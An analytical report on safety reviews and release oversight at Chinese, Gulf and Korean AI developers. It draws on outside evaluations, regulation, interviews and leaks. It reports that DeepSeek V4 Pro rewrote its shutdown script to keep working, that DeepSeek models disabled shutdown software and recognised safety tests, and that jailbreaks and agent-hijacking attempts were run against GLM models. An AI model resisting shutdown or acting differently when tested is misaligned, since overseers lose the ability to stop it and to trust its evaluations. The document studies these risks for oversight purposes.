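DeepSeek compared R1 with rival models on public safety benchmarks and its own tests. It rated the model's inherent safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rated R1 as safer when DeepSeek's risk control system filtered the conversations, but that higher rating applied to DeepSeek's own service. When DeepSeek gave these ratings, people had already been able to download R1 and run it without the filters for eight months.

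The comparison included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, so DeepSeek must have run at least that part of the evaluation after it released R1. It may have done other safety tests before the launch, but the published comparison cannot have informed the decision to release the weights.

### Z.ai's two-week wait with GLM-5.3

Z.ai published more than usual when it launched GLM-5.3, a 320-billion-parameter model, in the summer of 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it disclosed the model's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two tests of hacking ability, and released the weights under the permissive MIT licence only after vetted security partners had spent two weeks evaluating the model's safety.

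This is the only known case of Z.ai staging a release for a stated safety reason. It is stronger evidence than Moonshot's routine gap before releasing the K3.1 Pro weights, because Z.ai used the time for an evaluation and is not known to have waited in this way with GLM-5.2.

It is less clear whether the evaluation changed the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported on 29 September that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The testers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so they had an interest in the result. But anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the attacks.

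If the Anthropic figures are roughly right, Z.ai waited for the model to be reviewed and then released it with weak safeguards. The partners may have missed the weakness, or they may have reported it to Z.ai, which then decided that stronger refusals were not worth the effort in a model whose users can train refusals away. That argument has some merit for skilled attackers, but strong refusals would still slow down people who only know how to type a request. The two weeks may also have had another purpose, such as giving defenders a head start in repairing their software. In that case the wait reduced the risk even if the weights never changed.

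As far as is publicly known, Z.ai has not linked the wait to a committee or team of its own. The published scores also served more than one purpose, since a high CyberGym score can alert regulators that a model may be dangerous and show security companies that it may be worth buying.

### Safety results in the Gulf and South Korea

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, and no comparable count exists for the Gulf or South Korea. Individual launches give a mixed picture.

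| Developer | Example | Safety result at launch? |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | K2 Think (September 2025), developed with the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI | Yes, in the technical report |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon-H1 (May 2025) | None known |
| Naver | HyperCLOVA X (August 2023) | No; results followed in a technical report in April 2024 |
| LG | K-EXAONE (around the start of 2026) | Yes, in the technical report |
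| Samsung | Gauss2 (November 2024) | None known |

These tests mostly measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its refusals) or avoids biased and toxic answers. They are useful for judging a chatbot but provide little information about whether a model could help build a weapon. The examples are too few, and some are too old, to give a rate for either region. Samsung uses its models mainly inside the company and in its products, so it has less reason to publish a model card than a developer that releases weights.

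### GLM-5.2 under test

Outsiders can test a released model even if its developer publishes nothing. If they find a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, either nobody at the company reviewed the model, a review missed the problem, or the company knew about it and accepted the risk. The details of the test sometimes make one of these explanations more likely.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, completed an assessment 22 days later. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached almost the same result on short hacking tasks. On longer tasks, it placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.5, from November 2025,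 and it estimated that the model was four to seven months behind the best closed models.

CAISI then tested the model's safeguards in two ways. It first made 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or evading common defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 never refused. In each task, an AI agent receives a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and tries to build a working attack in up to 300 steps.

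This pattern makes it unlikely that Z.ai neglected safety entirely, because a model does not learn to refuse malicious requests and withstand jailbreaks by accident. Somebody at Z.ai had worked on safety in conversations, but the company may not have tested what the model would do as an agent, which would mean its review was weak. Or it may have known about the behaviour and accepted it, since the ExploitBench tasks state no malicious purpose and refusing them would make the model less useful to people who test their own software.

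In another part of the assessment, CAISI tried 31 public methods of hijacking an agent running on GLM-5.2, such as hiding instructions in an email the agent reads, and none worked. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its hosted service, but left the American models' filters on for the safeguard tests. The comparison is fair for people who download the weights but may understate the safety of Z.ai's own service. It also understates how easily a skilled user could misuse the weights, because CAISI tried only prompts and did not retrain the model to stop refusing. CAISI is part of a government that sees China as a rival in AI, but the close agreement between its results and the British institute's makes bias in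 the hacking scores less likely.

According to CAISI, Z.ai reported coding benchmarks for GLM-5.2 but no results on hacking, agent security or safeguards. In its 2025 survey answers, Z.ai said it had trained a model to excel at dangerous tasks before release. If it did the same with GLM-5.2, it must have known roughly what CAISI later found, and the best explanation for the release is that it accepted the risk. Otherwise, its review became weaker while its models became more dangerous.

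### DeepSeek's models and the off switch

DeepSeek paid for one of the most detailed outside tests of a Chinese model. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, covers the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released on 13 August 2026. Concordia posted the assessment on its site on 26 November, 105 days after the model's release, though press reports date it to 25 November. Concordia designed the tests and ran them through an API. It agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

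One test placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro in a working environment with a script that would switch it off after it finished a task. The model rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one run the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working.

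Faisal reports that the model showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 80% of the unguarded runs. If the 40% figure for shutdown resistance covers the same runs, the model must have both resisted and shown these signs in at least 20% of them (40 + 80 − 100), or at least half of the runs where it resisted.

A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, in which case the true rate of resistance would be higher than 40%. It might also treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle and interfere with it more readily than it would in real work. Concordia therefore advises caution in interpreting the result. The research group Neo Research had already found in June that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 could tell when they were being tested (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Safety bodies that rely on the same kind of test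 before release face the same problem.

A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, found similar behaviour in another DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, released on 17 October. Fangcun tested the model without funding or special access from DeepSeek. In AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), Fangcun reported that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the testers explicitly told the model to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2%.

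The near match between 39% and 40% is probably a coincidence, because the models and tests differed. The fall to 2% is more informative. If DeepSeek had found the problem before launch, it could have added such an instruction to its hosted service within minutes, without delaying the model, and outsiders would hardly have noticed. The instruction would not protect people who run the open weights unless they added it themselves.

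Concordia also found that safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the risk. Stan reports that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas. DeepSeek was therefore still offering a model with weaknesses that outsiders had already pointed out, although the August version was much safer than April's.

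That improvement is the best sign in these tests that somebody inside DeepSeek acted on safety. It is not evidence of a changed release in the stricter sense, because nobody outside the company knows what the August version would have been like without safety work. It could have come from engineers who read FAR.AI's results, from reviewers who sent an early version back, or from generally better training methods.

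Concordia rated V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas it examined: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. If DeepSeek's own tests agreed, V4 Pro would be L1 in every area under the policy the company published a week later. DeepSeek's ethics committee would have had no vote on releasing the weights, despite the shutdown result. A model less capable than its rivals can still resist shutdown, so DeepSeek would have to catch this through the policy's separate tests of a model's inclinations.

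DeepSeek deserves some credit for paying for a test that it could not suppress, but the assessment came too late to influence the August release. DeepSeek's next model card could show that the assessment affected a later decision if it described the shutdown problem and what the company had done about it. Concordia is also not fully independent, because it helped write the risk framework that DeepSeek uses for its red lines and may want more such contracts.

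### Results without names

Chinese state institutions also test models, but they often do not disclose which ones failed. In July 2025, the state research institute CAICT published safety results for 15 models that write code: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI reports that CAICT classed one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

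Most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous, so an outsider who knows only the totals can do little more than guess which companies had the high-risk models. If CAICT had assigned the two high-risk ratings at random, the chance that at least one went to Alibaba would be 86%, compared with 48% for Zhipu and 26% for DeepSeek. These chances differ only because the companies had different numbers of models in the test.

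CAICT did not name the models it rated high-risk, so outsiders cannot check whether the developers repaired them, withdrew them or ignored the rating. CAICT could test the same models again and publish the results, even without names, to show whether the developers had fixed the problems.

CAICT also reported that attempts to trick an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 raised its rate of harmful answers by 200%. That means the rate tripled, but the figure doesn't show whether it rose from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, which would call for very different responses.

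CAICT sometimes names the model it tested. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new kind of content security risk. This risk concerns what a model might write, so it belongs with the content rules the regulator already enforces.

CAICT invited companies to register their models for its 2026 round, with tests in June and July followed by certificates and published results. A developer could use these tests in its pre-launch review. But registration is voluntary, so a company can leave out a model it expects to fail, and even a long list of certificates would not show that the riskiest models had passed. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-backed testing institution has extended its benchmark to frontier risks and AI agents. The newsletter's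 summary does not identify the institution as CAICT.

### Grades for oversight

Two international indexes grade developers on related questions. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the more relevant one because it compares companies' rules for release decisions. DeepSeek's overall F in the July 2026 edition is less informative about its safety body because the grade covers many subjects besides oversight.

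The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, awards companies up to 100 points for what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, DeepSeek received 32 and Alibaba 26, while the average for all 13 companies was about 41. These totals are hard to interpret as grades for oversight because many of the points are for information about training data, computing power and the use of models. A company could gain 20 points without revealing anything about who approves a release. None of the 13 companies was from the Gulf or South Korea.

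Both indexes rely heavily on documents, which gives companies an incentive to write them. DeepSeek's December policy should raise its oversight scores in the next editions, even if its ethics committee has not refused or changed a release by then.

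## Interviews, job postings and why inside decisions stay hidden

Company documents rarely record who argued for a delay and who overruled them. Employees could provide this information, but there is no known interview in which safety staff at Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, Naver, LG or G42 describe a decision to hold back or change a particular model. By one count, five of nine founders or chief executives of Chinese developers had made no public statement on frontier safety. This is weak evidence about internal reviews, since how much a chief executive talks about safety may not reflect how strictly the company reviews its models, or whether it reviews them at all.

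### Tang Jie's letter

Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, has been more outspoken. In a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, titled "The great wave has arrived", he announced a two-year plan called Touch High. The plan puts progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, ahead of short-term revenue.

Z.ai's plan has four parts, according to National Business Daily. The first three are models that can carry out very long projects, large teams of AI agents that organise their own work, and models that train themselves, including by restructuring their own code inside a secure sandbox. The fourth is safety governance. Tang wrote that safety constraints must become firmer as capabilities grow, and promised resources on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan, for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a model's decisions to the artificial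 neurons that produce them.

Ten billion yuan would be a very large sum for Z.ai, almost six times the annualised revenue of the platform where it sells access to its models (1.7 billion yuan in March 2026). If the research succeeded, a safety body could see why a model behaves well in a test, which would help with models that recognise when they are being tested. But a research budget doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release, and the same plan includes building self-modifying systems, which a reviewer would probably worry about most.

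The letter also addressed people outside the company. 36Kr, which obtained it, printed a dedication to everyone at the company and to "partners" who care about the future of AI. A commentary on the letter, 虎嗅网's *智谱，害怕成为下一个MiniMax* (2026), argues that Tang was really addressing investors. MiniMax's market value had just fallen below HK$100 billion after its early shareholders became free to sell, and Z.ai's had dropped from over HK$1 trillion to about HK$730 billion. On this reading, Tang hardly mentioned coding, Z.ai's most successful business, because he didn't want investors to value the company like an ordinary software firm, and talk of safety would help present it as close to building something very powerful.

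The commentary's account of Tang's motives is a guess, but the timing fits, since Z.ai's first shareholders had become free to sell their shares three days earlier. The promise may also have been aimed at regulators. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* notes a Reuters report of 7 July that Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The promise would be better evidence of Z.ai's priorities if the company later reported what it spent on interpretability and what it found.

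Tang's other statements suggest that he expects dangerous models soon. In June he told Elon Musk on X that before the end of the year China would have a model on a par with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is known for its hacking ability. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports his more recent statement that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, would require international cooperation to keep the world safe. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist calling self-improvement "a very plain idea". These remarks leave open whether Z.ai would publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos.

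### What staff have told visitors

In the spring of 2026, a group of British and American AI writers spent nine days visiting Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud, and asked them similar questions. *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, one visitor's account in Lingua Sinica, leaves open whether these companies would publish a model like Mythos and what safeguards they would apply.

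At Moonshot, technicians called AI safety research "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence because the company had too little computing power for the problem to arise. One was more worried about jobs. By October, however, Moonshot had removed security data from K3.1 Pro to make it worse at hacking. The technicians may not have spoken for the company, they may have been dismissing only the more distant risks, or the company's view may have changed as its models improved. A few conversations in the spring would have been a poor guide to that decision.

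A developer who trained AI agents at an unnamed company came closer to describing an internal safety process. The developer said the main difficulty was stopping the agents from hacking websites. The team had written its own safety framework, drawing partly on METR's work. If the people who train a model also write its safety rules, they can change the model long before a committee sees it. Those changes might never appear in the committee's records, let alone in public.

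Lingua Sinica gives good reasons to be cautious about all of this. The visitors met only a few people at each company, who were trying to make a good impression. Some meetings were in conference rooms where sensitive questions were out of place. An anonymous source told The Beijing News that the visit was also an opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad.

Analysts who follow the companies offer a second-hand view. Paul Triolo told the newsletter AI Proem that researchers inside the large developers, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, were really concerned that governments could not keep up, and that people were discussing tiered releases. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. These views are compatible,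 since a researcher can worry about powerful models and still assume that an American company will meet the worst problems first. A safety body that shared this assumption would have little reason to delay a model that trails the American leaders.

### A DeepSeek researcher and the censors

The most widely read statement by a DeepSeek employee in 2026 was an essay about living with AI that surpasses human abilities. Liu Shengyu, who writes kernels (the low-level programs that make models run fast on chips), published it on his personal blog in September, just after the release of V4.1-Flash. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates long passages of it.

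Liu expected society to drift towards one of two extremes. In one, AI raises everyone's standard of living and brings about something like communism. In the other, a few technology companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He broke off after one sentence on the communist future, explaining in brackets that he worried the post would not otherwise "clear the censors".

The remark shows that a DeepSeek employee left something out of a post because he thought the censors wouldn't allow it. It concerned politics, not safety reviews, so it doesn't show that Chinese censors suppress news of withheld models. But a colleague writing about a dangerous model might leave out details for the same reason, particularly if the story also involved the state, and outsiders wouldn't know.

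Liu also said he would not try to slow DeepSeek down by slacking off or sabotaging a training run, because other companies would carry on and AI would make his skills worthless anyway. He stayed at DeepSeek because it publishes its models, which he hoped would stop a few companies from controlling the technology. He was especially hostile to Anthropic and compared the prospect of it controlling AGI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

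If many of Liu's colleagues share his view that open publication protects against concentrated power, DeepSeek's ethics committee could find it hard to withhold weights, because those staff would see a refusal as dangerous in itself. Researchers also have a professional motive to publish openly. A Moonshot researcher told Lingua Sinica that without open source "no-one knows who we are".

*중 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* (박, 2026) reports that the post had more than 100,000 views within two days. Liu then added that the views were his own and that he had not meant the essay to be about Anthropic. Zhang writes that, as of 18 September, DeepSeek had neither supported Liu nor asked him to delete the post. The company therefore tolerated at least one very frank employee. But Liu had attacked its American competitors, so his case does not show how DeepSeek would treat someone who wrote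 that its managers had ignored a safety warning.

### What a job posting can show

A job posting shows that on a certain date a company intended to fill a role, and often where the role belonged in the organisation. The list of duties is the most informative part. An employee who "runs red-team tests before launch" supplies evidence for a decision, while one who "approves models for release" helps to make it. A phrase such as "supports release decisions" could describe either.

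The reporting line also matters, because a tester who reports to the general counsel or the board has more room to object than one who reports to the head of the product, who wants to launch it. In China, an advertisement for a safety specialist may also be for someone who moderates political content or protects servers, so the listed risks are a better guide than the job title.

A job posting does not show that the company hired anyone or that managers listen to the person they hired. An advertisement that runs for a year is ambiguous too, because the company may be building a large team or failing to fill one position. Finding the successful candidate on a professional network would confirm that the job was filled, but only an account of a real launch could show that the person had any influence.

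On 1 January 2024, Naver set up the Future AI Center directly under its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon* reports that Ha Jung-woo led it, with a team of about 100. Ha could therefore take a concern to Choi without first persuading a product manager, but the reporting line doesn't show whether any release changed as a result.

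But Naver made the centre responsible for advancing its AI technology as well as making it safer. The 100 people worked on AI strategy in general, and the article does not give the number who tested models. It lists safety research and ethics policy among the centre's duties, but no power over releases. Naver's framework, published five months later, gave the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. This kind of announcement also goes out of date quickly; Ha left in June 2025 to become the South Korean president's senior secretary for AI.

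### Reports that go to governments

Developers have few legal reasons to tell the public about a release decision, though they must tell governments some things. The table shows how the main conditions differ between the three countries. Its last row gives each country's 2025 press freedom ranking from Reporters Without Borders, out of 180 countries.

| | China | UAE | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
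| Where safety information goes | Internet regulator, through the state pre-release review | US government, under the conditions of G42's chip licences | Science ministry, for models above a computing threshold |
| Ownership | DeepSeek is private; Alibaba, Tencent, Z.ai and MiniMax are listed | G42 is private; the Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the government | Naver, Kakao and Samsung are listed |
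| Protection for insiders | State Council guidance from 2019 covers reports to regulators | Rules differ between free zones and the rest of the country | A statute covers reports about breaches of listed laws |
| Press freedom rank | 178 | 164 | 61 |

China's most detailed recent guidance is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026 by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 drafted it with companies and research institutes, under the internet regulator's guidance, to build consensus on how to manage AI risks. The framework is not a law, so it cannot compel developers to publish their release decisions.

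The framework puts innovation first but also directs developers and regulators to keep to a safety bottom line. It assigns responsibilities to AI developers, providers and users. It also calls for work on common rules for catastrophic risks, and for public scrutiny to complement government supervision and industry self-discipline.

TC260, a Chinese standards committee, also lists secrecy among the risks of closed models. It says the developer designs the safety mechanisms alone, the rules are opaque, and outsiders can hardly audit them. Foreign observers face much the same problem. Thorbecke reports that officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. Such a law could benefit the public by requiring developers to disclose this information, but it could just as easily require more confidential filings.

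Companies also have reason to speak to the regulator before they speak to the public, because they need its permission to operate in China. Lingua Sinica cites a late-night conversation for the claim that the regulator was leaving developers fairly free for the time being. The industry seemed to assume that each company should do as much as possible before somebody stopped it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a binding law, took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. For systems trained with the most computing power, they must also identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a process for handling accidents. They submit the results to the science minister, but this part of the law does not require publication.

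The threshold for these extra duties is 10^26 computing operations used in training. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the parameters the model uses for each token by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. An invented model that uses 32 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations,

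or about 4% of the threshold. A Korean developer could train quite a large model without having to submit a safety report, though it might still have duties if customers used the model in sensitive areas such as health care or hiring.

The UAE's 2024 charter for the development and use of AI sets out principles such as safety, transparency and human oversight, but it is not a licensing law. For G42, the conditions attached to American chip licences may matter more, because they require reports to Washington and the US could refuse further chips. The Technology Innovation Institute is part of the Abu Dhabi government, so officials can ask about a model without anyone publishing the answer.

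### Shareholders and courts

Outsiders can learn somewhat more about a company if it is listed on a stock exchange. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, where companies must promptly disclose information likely to move their share price materially. A cancelled flagship model could easily qualify, since models are these companies' main business. But the law exempts trade secrets that a company has kept confidential. A company that had to announce a delay could also describe the effect on revenue without naming the committee that requested the delay.

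Investors mostly follow financial figures. 36Kr and the commentary both repeated one number from Z.ai's annual results, the 60-fold growth in its platform's annualised revenue. A sentence about safety reviews in the same report would attract less attention unless it explained a missed launch or a fall in sales.

Naver's annual business reports are a more promising source. Listed Korean companies must disclose the meetings of their board and its committees, including agenda items and outcomes. At Naver, these bodies make the final decision on risky systems, so a refusal to approve one could appear in the reports. However, the agenda titles are short and might not identify the model. This method would work less well for Samsung, which earns so much from chips and phones that a delayed AI model might never reach its board.

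Private developers such as DeepSeek and G42 do not have to disclose anything to the stock market, and their talks with investors are not public.

Lawsuits could reveal what a company knew before a release. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that China's Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software. A person harmed by a chatbot must show both that the harm occurred and that the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous.

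In principle, this makes internal reviews highly relevant. If a safety team had warned that an agent would attack websites and management released it anyway, the warning would be strong evidence of fault. But Chinese plaintiffs have less power than American ones to obtain a company's internal documents, so they may never learn that the warning existed. The rule could also discourage written warnings, because a company that fears such a case may prefer to hear its reviewers' concerns orally.

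### Insiders and the press

Whistleblower laws usually protect employees who report lawbreaking, but a company can ignore a safety warning and release a dangerous model without breaking any law. South Korea's statute, for example, covers breaches of the laws on an official list, so it might not protect an engineer at Naver who reported a lawful board decision they considered terribly risky.

In 2019, China's State Council issued guidance telling regulators to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations or major hidden dangers. This wording is broad enough that a dangerous model could count as a hidden danger even if it were legal. However, the guidance covers reports to the authorities, so the public might not learn of them. In the UAE, protection depends partly on where the employer is registered. The Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with its own commercial laws,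 introduced whistleblower regulations in 2024, but these do not cover companies in the rest of the country.

Telling a journalist is riskier in all three countries, because employment contracts and trade-secret laws can make it an offence or a reason for dismissal. A Chinese or Emirati newspaper might also be unable to print the story. South Korea's press is much freer and ranks close to that of the United States, which was 57th for press freedom, so censorship is a poor explanation for the lack of known cases at Naver, LG or Samsung. Commercial secrecy may be the reason or, more simply, these companies may not yet have had a model dangerous enough to hold back.

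### What makes American decisions easier to see

American developers also choose what to reveal. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose what role its safety bodies played in the Astra slowdown. The main difference from Chinese, Gulf and Korean developers is that more information about American companies comes out against their wishes.

Some evidence comes from staff, through leaks and public resignations. Thorbecke mentions employees at OpenAI and Anthropic who were reportedly worried that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely. Outsiders can learn from such a leak that a model exists before the company announces it, which is the hardest thing to discover about a withheld model. Zhang describes how Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 frightened many ordinary Americans, while Chinese observers were sceptical. A resignation shows that somebody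 disagreed strongly with the company, but it may not reveal anything about a particular release.

Occasionally a leak reveals how a safety body worked. According to 2025 reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. An outsider could not have discovered this from anything OpenAI had published.

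American courts can also force companies to hand over internal messages, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made many of its founders' emails public. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. It also protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities even if the company has broken no law, a case that Korean law may not cover.

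The gap in published reports is narrowing. According to Thorbecke, Tencent has published an 81-page system card for Hy4 that includes outside evaluations of severe risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company. Detailed cards make it easier to check whether a developer knew about a danger when it released a model, but they are less useful for learning who wanted to delay the release.

Information leaks from Chinese companies too. Thompson mentions a transcript of a closed-door investor meeting in May 2026 at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described his commitment to building AGI. Anonymous sources revealed DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips and ByteDance's suspended video model. A safety veto might be less likely to leak, because far fewer people may know about it. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 2% chance of passing it to a journalist, independently of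 the others. If 50 people attend an investor meeting, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. For a committee of seven, the minimum size of DeepSeek's, it is about 13%. The engineers who built a blocked model would notice that it had not been released, but the committee's members might be the only ones who knew why.
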